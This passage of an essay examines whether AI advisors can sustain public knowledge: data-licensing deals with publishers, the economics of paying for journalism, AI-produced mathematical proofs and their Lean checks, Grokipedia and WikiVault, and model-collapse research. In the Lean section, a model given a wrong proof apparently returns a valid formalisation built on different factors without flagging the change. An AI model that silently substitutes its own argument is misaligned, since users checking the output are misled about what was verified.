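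A private supplier can also stop supplying, even to a central bank, which has more influence than most private clients. ADP gave the Federal Reserve a more detailed weekly feed for years, but stopped shortly after a Fed governor cited it in a speech on 28 August 2025. According to Accounting Today's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed*, it isn't clear why the arrangement ended. ADP later began publishing weekly estimates for everyone, but the Fed had lost a source just before the official figures stopped.

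### What AI developers pay for

An AI company with millions of customers has more to gain from a healthy press than a single pension fund does. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Fang explains why demand for reliable information might grow. Almost anyone can open a municipal budget today, but few people can make sense of it. If AI can explain it to the rest, many more people will have a use for such information. Fang expects the value to move from finished articles to the work behind them, such as verification.

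Fang's example is *iTromsø*, a newspaper in Arctic Norway with an editorial staff of 25. It studied whether Airbnb rentals push up house prices, and published the uncertainty along with the results. She imagines the same analysis running continuously wherever people ask that question, so an AI assistant could consult it when a user in Barcelona wonders whether to buy a flat.

Fang calls this an opportunity, not an inevitability, and she doesn't say that AI developers would pay for it. Nick Thompson of *The Atlantic* expects them to pay, but only for current news. Gorchinskaya reports that licensing deals were frequent in 2024 but had become much rarer by 2025. If Thompson is right, a newspaper whose chief asset is forty years of council coverage has very little to sell compared with one that breaks news every day.

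The known deals are not encouraging for the people who produce the information. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly reported sales of data for AI. News was the largest category, with 26 deals, and OpenAI was the most frequent buyer, with 24. Only 16 deals disclosed an amount, for a total of $677.3 million. One contract with News Corp, worth roughly $250 million over five years, equals more than a third of that total. For comparison, Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle one privacy case in Texas.

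Buyers often pay a lump sum that doesn't rise if they use the material more. Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who created the data, and the only public amount among those six is $2,500. The discussion site Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues call this pattern an "economic data processing inequality", meaning that each step from raw data to finished model makes the data more useful but leaves a smaller share of the money with those who produced it. The name alludes to a mathematical theorem, but the economic pattern is not mathematically inevitable. Their sample leaves out private deals and leans towards large American ones, so undisclosed deals may have better terms.

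The form of payment matters as much as the amount. A lump sum for an archive pays for work a newspaper has already done, and the publisher may spend it on new reporting or on dividends. A contract for current news gives the publisher some reason to keep reporting, because the contract won't be worth renewing if the newsroom closes.

Small publishers rarely get either. Gorchinskaya recently judged grant applications from about six dozen small and medium-sized outlets in various countries and found none with plans for AI beyond basic use in the newsroom. Each publisher would also have to negotiate with a company that could easily do without it.

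Charging per crawl could spare publishers the negotiation. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, introduced a system that lets a site charge AI crawlers for each page they fetch. A crawler that doesn't agree to the price receives a request for payment instead of the page. But the site is paid once per fetch, however many people later read the answer. If the Aldersby weekly charged one cent, and five AI companies fetched its nitrate story every day for a month, it would earn $1.50. A higher price might help, unless the crawlers then took the story from a cheaper site that had rewritten it.

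Wikipedia can't sell its text because of its open licence. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports that crawlers account for 65% of the most expensive traffic at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia. Through Wikimedia Enterprise, which the foundation launched in 2021, companies pay for a fast and dependable feed of the same free content. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers. The money supports the organisation that runs the site. None of it goes to the volunteer who added the sentence about the Aldersby well, who doesn't expect a share, or to the newspaper she cited.

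Jia and colleagues propose a market that would trace data back to its producers and pay them according to how much the data improves a model. One way to divide the money is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each contributor the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose an answer about the well is worth 12 and needs both the laboratory's report and the weekly's story explaining it. The laboratory and the weekly would get 6 each.

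If another site rewrites the weekly's story and the laboratory can use either version, the shares become 8 for the laboratory and 2 for each site. The weekly loses two thirds of its income, and the copy earns as much as the original. To pay the original more, the market would need a way to establish which story came first. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet solved how to trace data through a model's development or how to protect prices for data with many substitutes.

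### An investigation that costs 100

Even with fair prices, somebody has to decide that a piece of reporting is worth buying. An investigation that costs 100 and is worth 10 to each of 50 people has a total value of 500, but none of them would spend 100 to gain 10. Unless they find a way to share the cost, the investigation doesn't happen.

If all 50 use an advisor from the same company, and that company can turn 40% of the value into revenue, it would earn 200. It would pay for the investigation because it would still make a profit of 100. A large buyer can therefore overcome free-riding out of self-interest.

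With several developers, the result depends on how they divide the users. The table assumes that each has an equal share and that every developer can use the findings once somebody publishes them.

| Number of developers | Revenue for each | Would one pay the 100 alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | It would only break even |
| 3 | 67 | No |
| 5 | 40 | No |

Five developers could split the cost, paying 20 each and earning 40. But each would do better by letting the other four pay, since it would still earn 40 and spend nothing. If two dropped out, the rest would still profit, but if a third did, they would lose money by continuing. Companies that deal with each other for years might keep such an agreement going, though regulators may be wary of the largest AI companies agreeing on what to pay the press.

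A single dominant developer would remove the free-riding, but as the only buyer, it could offer the newspaper barely more than 100 and keep nearly all of the gain. Buying is already somewhat concentrated. According to Jia and colleagues, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity together made more than 40% of the known purchases.

An exclusive contract would give a developer another reason to pay, because facts that only its advisor had could attract its rivals' customers. But copyright doesn't protect those facts, so they would soon leak through users and other publications. If they didn't leak, the source would no longer be public, and poorer users would be no better off than if the newspaper had closed.

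The 40% figure is also generous. Most customers pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so an investigation brings in money only if some of them would leave without it. They would have to notice that it was missing, which people rarely do when a story was never written. Breaking news is different, because a customer notices at once when her advisor can't tell her who won an election. This difference fits what Thompson expects developers to buy.

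Even a monopolist that captured the full 40% of the value would turn down some worthwhile work. It would refuse an investigation that cost 300 and was worth 500, because its revenue would be only 200. It would also refuse one that cost 100 and was worth 200 in total, 10 to each of 20 people in a small town, because its revenue would be only 80. Local councils and languages with few speakers would lose most.

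Much of a newspaper's value goes to people who never read it. The municipal bond study suggests that taxpayers in a county save money when officials know a reporter may be watching, but an AI company can't charge those taxpayers for the savings. AI companies that buy news may also prefer that some stories go unwritten. Gao and colleagues mention earlier research on the chemical company DuPont, which was by far the largest employer in one area. Local media there played down an environmental disaster caused by the company's emissions. A newsroom that depended on three AI companies for money would have a similar reason to cover them leniently.

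### Levies and public money

A levy would solve the problem in the table. If the law required each of the five developers to pay 20, the investigation would go ahead and none could drop out. Someone would still have to decide who receives the money, and a developer with other options might leave the market.

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required the largest platforms to pay for news. Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An AI developer could likewise keep its advisor from retrieving news there. That would probably hurt the developer more than the block hurt Meta, because people expect a general advisor to know what happened yesterday.

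British households that watch live television pay a licence fee that funds most of the BBC's public services. The BBC stories that Suzgun and colleagues used to test chatbots were produced under this system, and users anywhere can get the facts in them without paying. The fee funds the reporting even though foreigners and AI companies can free-ride on it.

The same principle applies to official statistics. Econbrowser's *Flying Blind*, a blog post on an earlier shutdown, argues that private producers will usually supply too little economic data because they can't collect its full value from those who benefit. ADP itself calls private-sector data "useful complements to government statistics" in ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026).

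Public money has its own weakness, because a government can end the reporting it funds, or threaten to, for reasons unrelated to the reporting's value. When Congress failed to agree on a budget, the shutdown cut off every user of the official figures on the same day. Earlier in 2025, President Trump had fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after large revisions to its job figures. Congress also withdrew about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting.

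Fixed rules reduce that risk. Since 1969, Norway has given production grants to small local newspapers and to papers competing with a larger local rival. Eligibility depends on circulation and similar criteria, so officials don't have to judge the coverage. A levy on AI developers could fund grants under similar rules in places that commercial buyers would skip, though it could still waste some money on papers that rarely send a reporter to a council meeting.

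Rebuild Local News proposes subsidizing 15,000 new reporters in the United States at about $60,000 each, or $900 million a year. It argues that this could pay for itself because the lack of local newspapers costs local governments $1.1 billion a year in extra interest. The group calculates that sum by applying a premium of 8.6 basis points, derived from Gao and colleagues, to the estimated debt of about 2,000 counties without a newspaper in their data.

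The extrapolation is shaky. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a county loses a newspaper, and they excluded 1,863 counties that had no daily paper at any time during their study period. Most of the counties in the group's estimate are therefore of a kind the research didn't examine. The $900 million also covers only salaries, not editors, lawyers or offices. On the other hand, the estimate omits the higher taxes and wasteful spending that Gao and colleagues found, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller.

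The proposed subsidy also indicates roughly how much money local reporting would need. One year of the subsidy would cost more than the $677.3 million disclosed across all 73 data deals, which span several years and cover photographs, academic work and forum posts as well as news.

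## The case that machines can produce their own knowledge

Rebuild Local News wants to spend $900 million a year, all of it on people. The most ambitious reply to the dependence argument is that AI advisors will not need most of these people, because machines will find things out themselves.

This position can accept the limit set by the data processing inequality, because advisors can get information from sources other than text. An advisor that reads a nitrate sensor in the eastern well every hour gets more information about the water than one that reads a story about last month's test. An advisor that proves a theorem needs no new observations. Models start by learning from human writing, as students learn from textbooks, but a student who goes into research may contribute more knowledge than she learned from others. If machines do the same, public knowledge could grow quickly even while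 newspapers and forums close. Kallel and El Louadi objected that the model of knowledge collapse leaves this out and gave AlphaFold as their example, and mathematics now offers a larger one.

The strength of the argument depends on what it takes to check a claim. A computer can check a formal proof or a piece of code on its own. Checking a claim about how an enzyme works requires an experiment, which takes time and materials but which another laboratory can repeat. Only someone who attended a closed council meeting, or who obtained a document or an account from someone who did, can establish what the council said there.

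### Proofs and programs

The software engineer with the rare bug can run her program to see whether a fix works. Her advisor can therefore try fifty fixes and keep the one that works, even if nobody has written about the bug. Mathematicians have a similar check in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

AI systems improved at research mathematics very quickly in 2026. In February a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. People had to check the solutions, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert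 review". By August the company could use software to check proofs instead. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, and staff helped write them up and translate them into Lean, a formal proof language. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes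 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One set of results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the mathematical equivalent of a Nobel prize.

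Most of the results have no machine-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 have one, about a third. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results, a figure from OpenAI's repository. The two counts may define a result differently, or OpenAI may have added proofs between the two reports. The company describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors.

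Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI later corrected others whose flaws had undermined their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

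The problems that the model failed to solve affect how far its 372 results can be trusted. Suppose it produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of them. About 37 of the 372 results would then be false. If the Lean proofs are sound, all 37 would be among the roughly 245 results without one, so about 15% of those unchecked results would be wrong. The 1% is invented, but OpenAI could replace it with a real figure by publishing what happened on the other 3,600 problems. Sutherland has asked it to publish the failures, but so far it hasn't said which problems they were.

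Errors also accumulate when people build on unchecked work. If a new theorem relies on ten earlier results, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Results with sound Lean proofs don't have this problem, so a machine could in principle build on them for years without a person rereading the earlier proofs.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the paper published alongside it is correct. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, starting with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a translation into Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the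 correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code ran might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

The written proof and the Lean code also differ for Navier–Stokes. In one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses five, a stronger assumption that makes the theorem weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

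Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem, a classic question that no program can always answer. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it is little guide to how often a translation of an ordinary paper will go wrong. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the passage with the derivatives, it found the mismatch in under four minutes. Machines may therefore be able to do much of this checking as well, though in this case a mathematician first had to suspect that something was wrong.

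The mismatch hardly matters to an advisor that only needs to know whether a theorem is true, as long as somebody has confirmed that the formal statement means what the client thinks it means. It matters more to people who want to learn from the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the 372 and couldn't make sense of the paper. Not all of the manuscripts are that bad. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

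Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter on this problem in September, and more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. They warn that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. The drop in effort in the economic model is similar, since a young mathematician has less reason to spend three years on a problem that a machine might solve in an afternoon. But the letter is a forecast by people with a stake in the outcome, and a list of 372 newly solved problems could equally give them new questions to work on.

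It is also unclear how much the proofs relied on human ideas. Scientific American reported a dispute about whether OpenAI's publicity gave enough credit to the human ideas behind its results. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which it denies. Even if the proofs relied heavily on human ideas, they added to the number of proved theorems. That is good evidence that machines can add more knowledge than they take in mathematics, the subject where checking is easiest.

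### Experiments

An example from laboratory science is less clear-cut. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the work Claude had done. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

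Both statements can be true, because "helped" covers anything from tidying up a hypothesis to having the idea that made sense of the data. Determining how much Claude contributed would require knowing what the group already believed, what Claude suggested and which experiments then confirmed it. If the group's account is right, the enzyme is a poor example of a machine doing without upstream sources, because the discovery relied on four years of laboratory work that somebody chose to share with Claude.

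AI research is an easier test because its experiments run entirely on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a lack of physical laboratory equipment can't explain the rejections. The agents could run experiments, but there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify that an experiment answers the research question.

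In most sciences the equipment is a bottleneck too. If a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year and one in 50 is true, it will make about two discoveries a year, and an advisor that supplies 10,000 more hypotheses of the same quality won't change that. But if an advisor picks better hypotheses, so that one in ten is true, the laboratory will make about ten discoveries from the same 100 tests. AlphaFold helps biologists in this way by predicting which structures are likely before they do the slow work of determining them. It learned from structures that laboratories had already determined.

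Instruments such as the hourly sensor in the Aldersby well can replace some human observation. But sensors drift, so somebody has to compare this one with a laboratory sample from time to time, much as ADP compares its payroll figures with the official census. Adding more identical sensors would not help if they all drifted in the same direction.

### Documents, witnesses and interviews

The strongest argument for machine reporting comes from the town of Bell, where only someone who already suspected the manager would have asked for his contract. A machine could send the same request to each of California's nearly 500 cities every year, whether or not anyone suspected a problem, then read the replies and list the salaries that look unusual. No newspaper could afford to do this for every kind of contract in every town, but an AI system might do it for a few dollars per contract. Current models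 can draft such a request, read a scanned reply and turn a recording of a meeting into text.

Someone would still have to answer the requests. A small-town clerk who used to receive five a month might receive five hundred, and the council could respond by charging fees or taking longer to answer all of them, including any from the local reporter. Automated requests can also obtain only what officials wrote down.

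Testimony is even harder for a machine to gather. A technician who believes the council is hiding a bad result risks her job by talking about it. She may confide in a reporter she has met, whose newspaper has a lawyer and a reputation for protecting its sources. An AI system might be more patient and available at midnight, but she can't easily tell who operates it, where her words are stored or who would go to court to keep her name secret. Some people may prefer to talk to a machine, for instance if they are ashamed of what they did. But an advisor that calls a hundred people on behalf of one client would also have to explain to each of them why they should help him.

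A useful trial would give an AI agent an email account, a telephone line and a modest budget, and ask it to cover several towns for six months. Experienced reporters would cover the same towns separately. Judges who didn't know whose work they were reading would then count the true and important facts that neither could have found online at the start, as well as the errors and the people who refused to talk. Summarising public documents well would not be enough to pass, because much of what reporters find is not in any document yet. The news experiment by Suzgun and colleagues tested a much easier task, since the BBC had already done the reporting.

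### Encyclopedias written by machines

Reference works don't require new observations, so one might expect machines to write them well. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. The company's Grok model writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit.

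*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects, with nearly 600,000 citations in total. Each citation was classified by the kind of work cited, so a CNN report on YouTube counted as news rather than as a user's video. Grokipedia's articles had a smaller share of citations to academic work and journalism than their counterparts did, and a larger share to user-generated content, like social media posts and personal blogs, and to publications by campaign groups and think tanks. This pattern held across broad subjects, though its size varied.

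These categories describe a source's type, not its quality, and a think tank's report can be more accurate than a newspaper's. The sample also consists of the articles that Wikipedia's editors have revised most often, which are probably among its best. The earlier research that Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise is mixed. One group found that Grokipedia cites more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable, but that its 100 most-cited websites also include more academic and government sites than Wikipedia's do. That group classified whole websites, not individual works, which may explain part of the disagreement.

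Grokipedia gets its facts from elsewhere. In one of the earlier studies, about a third of its entries closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts, and the rest cited fewer references per word. An advisor that finds the same date in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source for it.

Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia in one respect. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also describe a study by Leung and Strumpf that followed 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia's launch, the biographies that also had Grokipedia articles received more page views and more human editing than before, and editing increased more where the two versions differed more. Perhaps editors saw a rival account and improved their own.

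Korean Wikipedia's editors instead used a language model themselves. One of them built a tool called WikiVault, with support from Wikimedia Korea, and released it in spring 2025. An editor can pick an English article and get a Korean draft with the links, citations and templates already converted, or describe a new subject and get a short draft based on a web search. The editor is expected to check the result before publishing it, and every edit made with the tool carries a visible tag.

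In the first ten months, 55 people used WikiVault. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that their contributions through the tool made up 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of all the text added to the site. Most of these people were already experienced editors and would have written some of that text by hand. But the articles were longer than usual and attracted a good number of readers.

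This helps anyone whose advisor looks things up in Korean, because a fact that used to be available only in English can now appear in a Korean article with its source attached. But drafts soon arrived faster than the community could review them, so editors organised extra reviewing and eventually limited how much people could use the tool. Song and colleagues also found that the translations carried over English Wikipedia editors' decisions about what deserved attention. Some editors responded by spending more time on Korean subjects that WikiVault couldn't readily write about, which is where a Korean encyclopedia has most to add.

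WikiVault worked as well as it did partly because experienced people were responsible for the output and could see which edits to check. OpenAI's release had much less of this oversight. It presented more than 700 papers, many over 100 pages long, to a profession that had no system for reviewing them.

### Who gets to see the results

Machine-made knowledge improves the public record only if someone publishes it. An engineer whose advisor fixes a bug in her code may tell nobody. A pension fund whose advisor works out from satellite pictures that a factory has stopped production will want to sell its shares in the factory's owner before telling anyone. In both cases the advisor produces its own knowledge, but only its client benefits.

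OpenAI gave away hundreds of mathematical results in 2026, including potentially useful ones, which seems to count against this worry. On 26 October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and released the model's output for experts to study. But mathematics may be the field where machine-made knowledge is most likely to become public, because AI companies gain by publishing theorems that advertise their models, while an investor gains nothing by advertising what she knows about a factory.

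Even there, companies have held some things back. On the same day, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof once they are convinced it is correct. That is a reasonable precaution after the withdrawals in October, but until then nobody else can use the result or check it for mistakes. OpenAI also says it spent millions of dollars of computing on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. If so, OpenAI may have paid to rediscover a result that Anthropic already had.

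Methods are harder to get than results. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked for the prompts and computing costs, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the cost of each problem. Since the model isn't public, outsiders can't repeat the work. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reported that the group also told AI companies it does not approve of testing closed models on hard open problems.

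Secrecy also has a downside for the client. Outside experts spotted the sign error within a day of publication, and a client who had kept those three papers to himself might have relied on them for years. This gives him a selfish reason to publish, but only when he needs other people to find his mistakes. He can be confident in a sound Lean proof or a program that passes its tests without showing it to anyone, so the knowledge that machines can best produce alone is also the easiest to keep private.

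People can respond by keeping their own work secret. Buckmaster has said it is unclear whether mathematicians who use AI models unwittingly gave them information that helped OpenAI reach the Navier–Stokes solution first. Infobae reports that one association of mathematicians has called on its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. If enough mathematicians keep their unfinished ideas off the web and out of AI chats, future models will have less to build on, even though all the theorems machines have published will remain available.

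## Does training on machine-written text spoil later models?

Even if mathematicians keep their unfinished ideas to themselves, the next models will train on a web that contains OpenAI's manuscripts, WikiVault's Korean drafts and a lot of much worse machine-written text. If that text makes models worse, advisors could decline even if every newspaper and laboratory carried on as before. Researchers call this decline model collapse, and they have shown it clearly in experiments where each model trains only on the previous model's output. It is much less certain under the conditions in which developers actually train models, partly because researchers use the term for several different things.

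### Nine generations of copies

The idea became widely known through a *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). In their account, each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next, and three kinds of error build up. The main one is statistical error, which arises because a finite sample leaves some things out and the next model cannot learn what is missing. The second arises when a model is the wrong kind for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to measurements with two peaks. The third comes from biases in the training procedure, which would remain even with unlimited data.

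When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first, even if every model is ideal and reproduces everything in its training collection in the right proportions. If three documents mention the nitrate in Aldersby's eastern well, the next collection of the same size will contain three such documents on average, but there is a 5% chance that it will contain none. Once the fact is gone, no later model can recover it. The chance of losing it is about 39% within five generations and 60% within ten. A fact that starts out in 100 documents has less than one chance in a million of disappearing within ten generations.

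Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

The researchers ran their language-model tests on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Then they split that text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block, and trained the next generation of the model on its output. They continued to generation nine and ran the whole sequence five times.

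The models were scored by their perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text had cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. However, these models made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain all of the improvement.

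The samples in the paper are more alarming than the scores. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. But even a perplexity of about 62 is far better than the 115 the model started from, so the later generations had kept a good part of what the first one learned.

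The models generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording had little chance of reaching the next training set. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that settings that make output less random remove rare material from the next model's training data. Shumailov and colleagues also tried penalising repeated phrases, in case repetition was the cause, but perplexity then doubled.

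### A bell curve that gets narrower

The same process is easier to follow with one variable. We draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 more from the new distribution, and repeat.

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average only 99% of the variance they came from. After t generations,

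expected variance = (99/100)^t

The variance is 37% of the original after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. Extreme values decline in frequency the most. At the start, about one draw in 22 falls more than two units from the mean. With the variance at 37% and the mean unchanged, only about one in 1,000 does.

A statistician can remove the 1% bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance. The average variance over many runs of the experiment then stays at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any one run still goes to zero with probability 1. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations and 0.6% after 500, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1.

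*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this difference matters because a developer trains only one line of models. An average over many hypothetical lines may look fine even when nearly all of them end badly.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 draws instead of 100, the expected variance would take 10,000 generations to fall to 37% of its starting value. The loss also depends on throwing away the original 100 numbers after the first round, but the statistician could keep them.

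### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues make that objection. New pages on the web don't delete the old ones, so the researchers asked what happens if each model generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and has to learn the weights. Let d be the number of inputs, σ² the variance of the random noise in the examples, and T the number of examples that each generation adds. The first model, trained on real data only, has an expected error of

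E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n × E₁, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The second batch makes up half of the data when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and so on. The noise in batch i therefore moves the model only 1/i as far as it would alone, and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

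Part of the benefit might come from having more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a case where developers discard the real data but make each new synthetic collection larger than the last. The error then grows slowly, roughly like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...

| Generations | Data replaced | Synthetic only, but growing | Added to real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
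| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | grows forever | grows forever | 1.64 |

*Error as a multiple of E₁*

By generation 100, real examples make up only 1% of the accumulated data, but the error has almost stopped rising. A small archive of real examples can therefore keep a model's error from growing without limit. But it doesn't make the synthetic data useful, because in this setting a developer who trained only on the first batch would have a lower error than one who used all the data.

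Experiments with language models agree with the theory. The researchers trained four small models, with between 9 million and 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Each generation of models then wrote a new collection of the same size. At every model size, error on stories like the originals rose when the new collection replaced the old one in the training data, and stayed level or fell when the new collection was added to the old one.

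But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data came from machines. Stories for kindergarten children also contain few obscure facts, so they are a poor test of whether such facts survive training on machine-written text.

The results were less reassuring for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image model on photographs of celebrities' faces and again let the data accumulate. Error rose much more slowly than with replacement, but it kept rising. Later models still generated men and women but apparently stopped generating glasses and accessories. The original photographs, including those with glasses, were in the training data the whole time, so keeping rare examples there evidently doesn't ensure that a model will go on reproducing them.

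### A limit that more data can't remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, give a more pessimistic answer for a mixture of real and synthetic data. They also use linear regression, but their synthetic examples come from a rule that differs consistently from the true one. If N is the total number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² the size of the difference between the two rules, then with plenty of data

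error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. Unless the synthetic share also shrinks towards zero, adding data eventually stops improving the model.

According to the paper's abstract, 1% synthetic data can be enough to harm a model. The formula supports this but also shows that the harm may be small. At a share of 1%, the permanent error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone, while at 50% it is a quarter. With 100 inputs, and σ² and c² both equal to 1, a developer whose data were 1% synthetic would need a million examples before the permanent error was as large as the ordinary error.

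Giving synthetic examples less weight helps only up to a point. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that the best weight approaches zero as data become plentiful, so the developer should eventually ignore the synthetic examples. An earlier paper by largely the same team, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), describes models "un-learning" skills when synthetic text enters their training data.

The apparent contradiction between the two camps comes from their different assumptions about errors. In the model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, each generation adds fresh random noise, and random errors partly cancel out. In the model of Dohmatob and colleagues, every synthetic example carries the same mistake, so adding more examples only repeats it. Machine-written text surely contains both kinds of error. One model's misprinted dates will differ from another's, but if most chatbots produce the false claim that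 boiling water removes nitrate, adding more of their pages will repeat it.

The important unknown is therefore the size of c² for real web text, which the theory can't supply. The language experiment in *Strong Model Collapse* used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters or slightly more and another set of children's stories. Mixing in synthetic stories made the models improve more slowly as the data grew. The researchers expected an eventual plateau but did not report reaching one in those mixtures.

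### Eight meanings of one term

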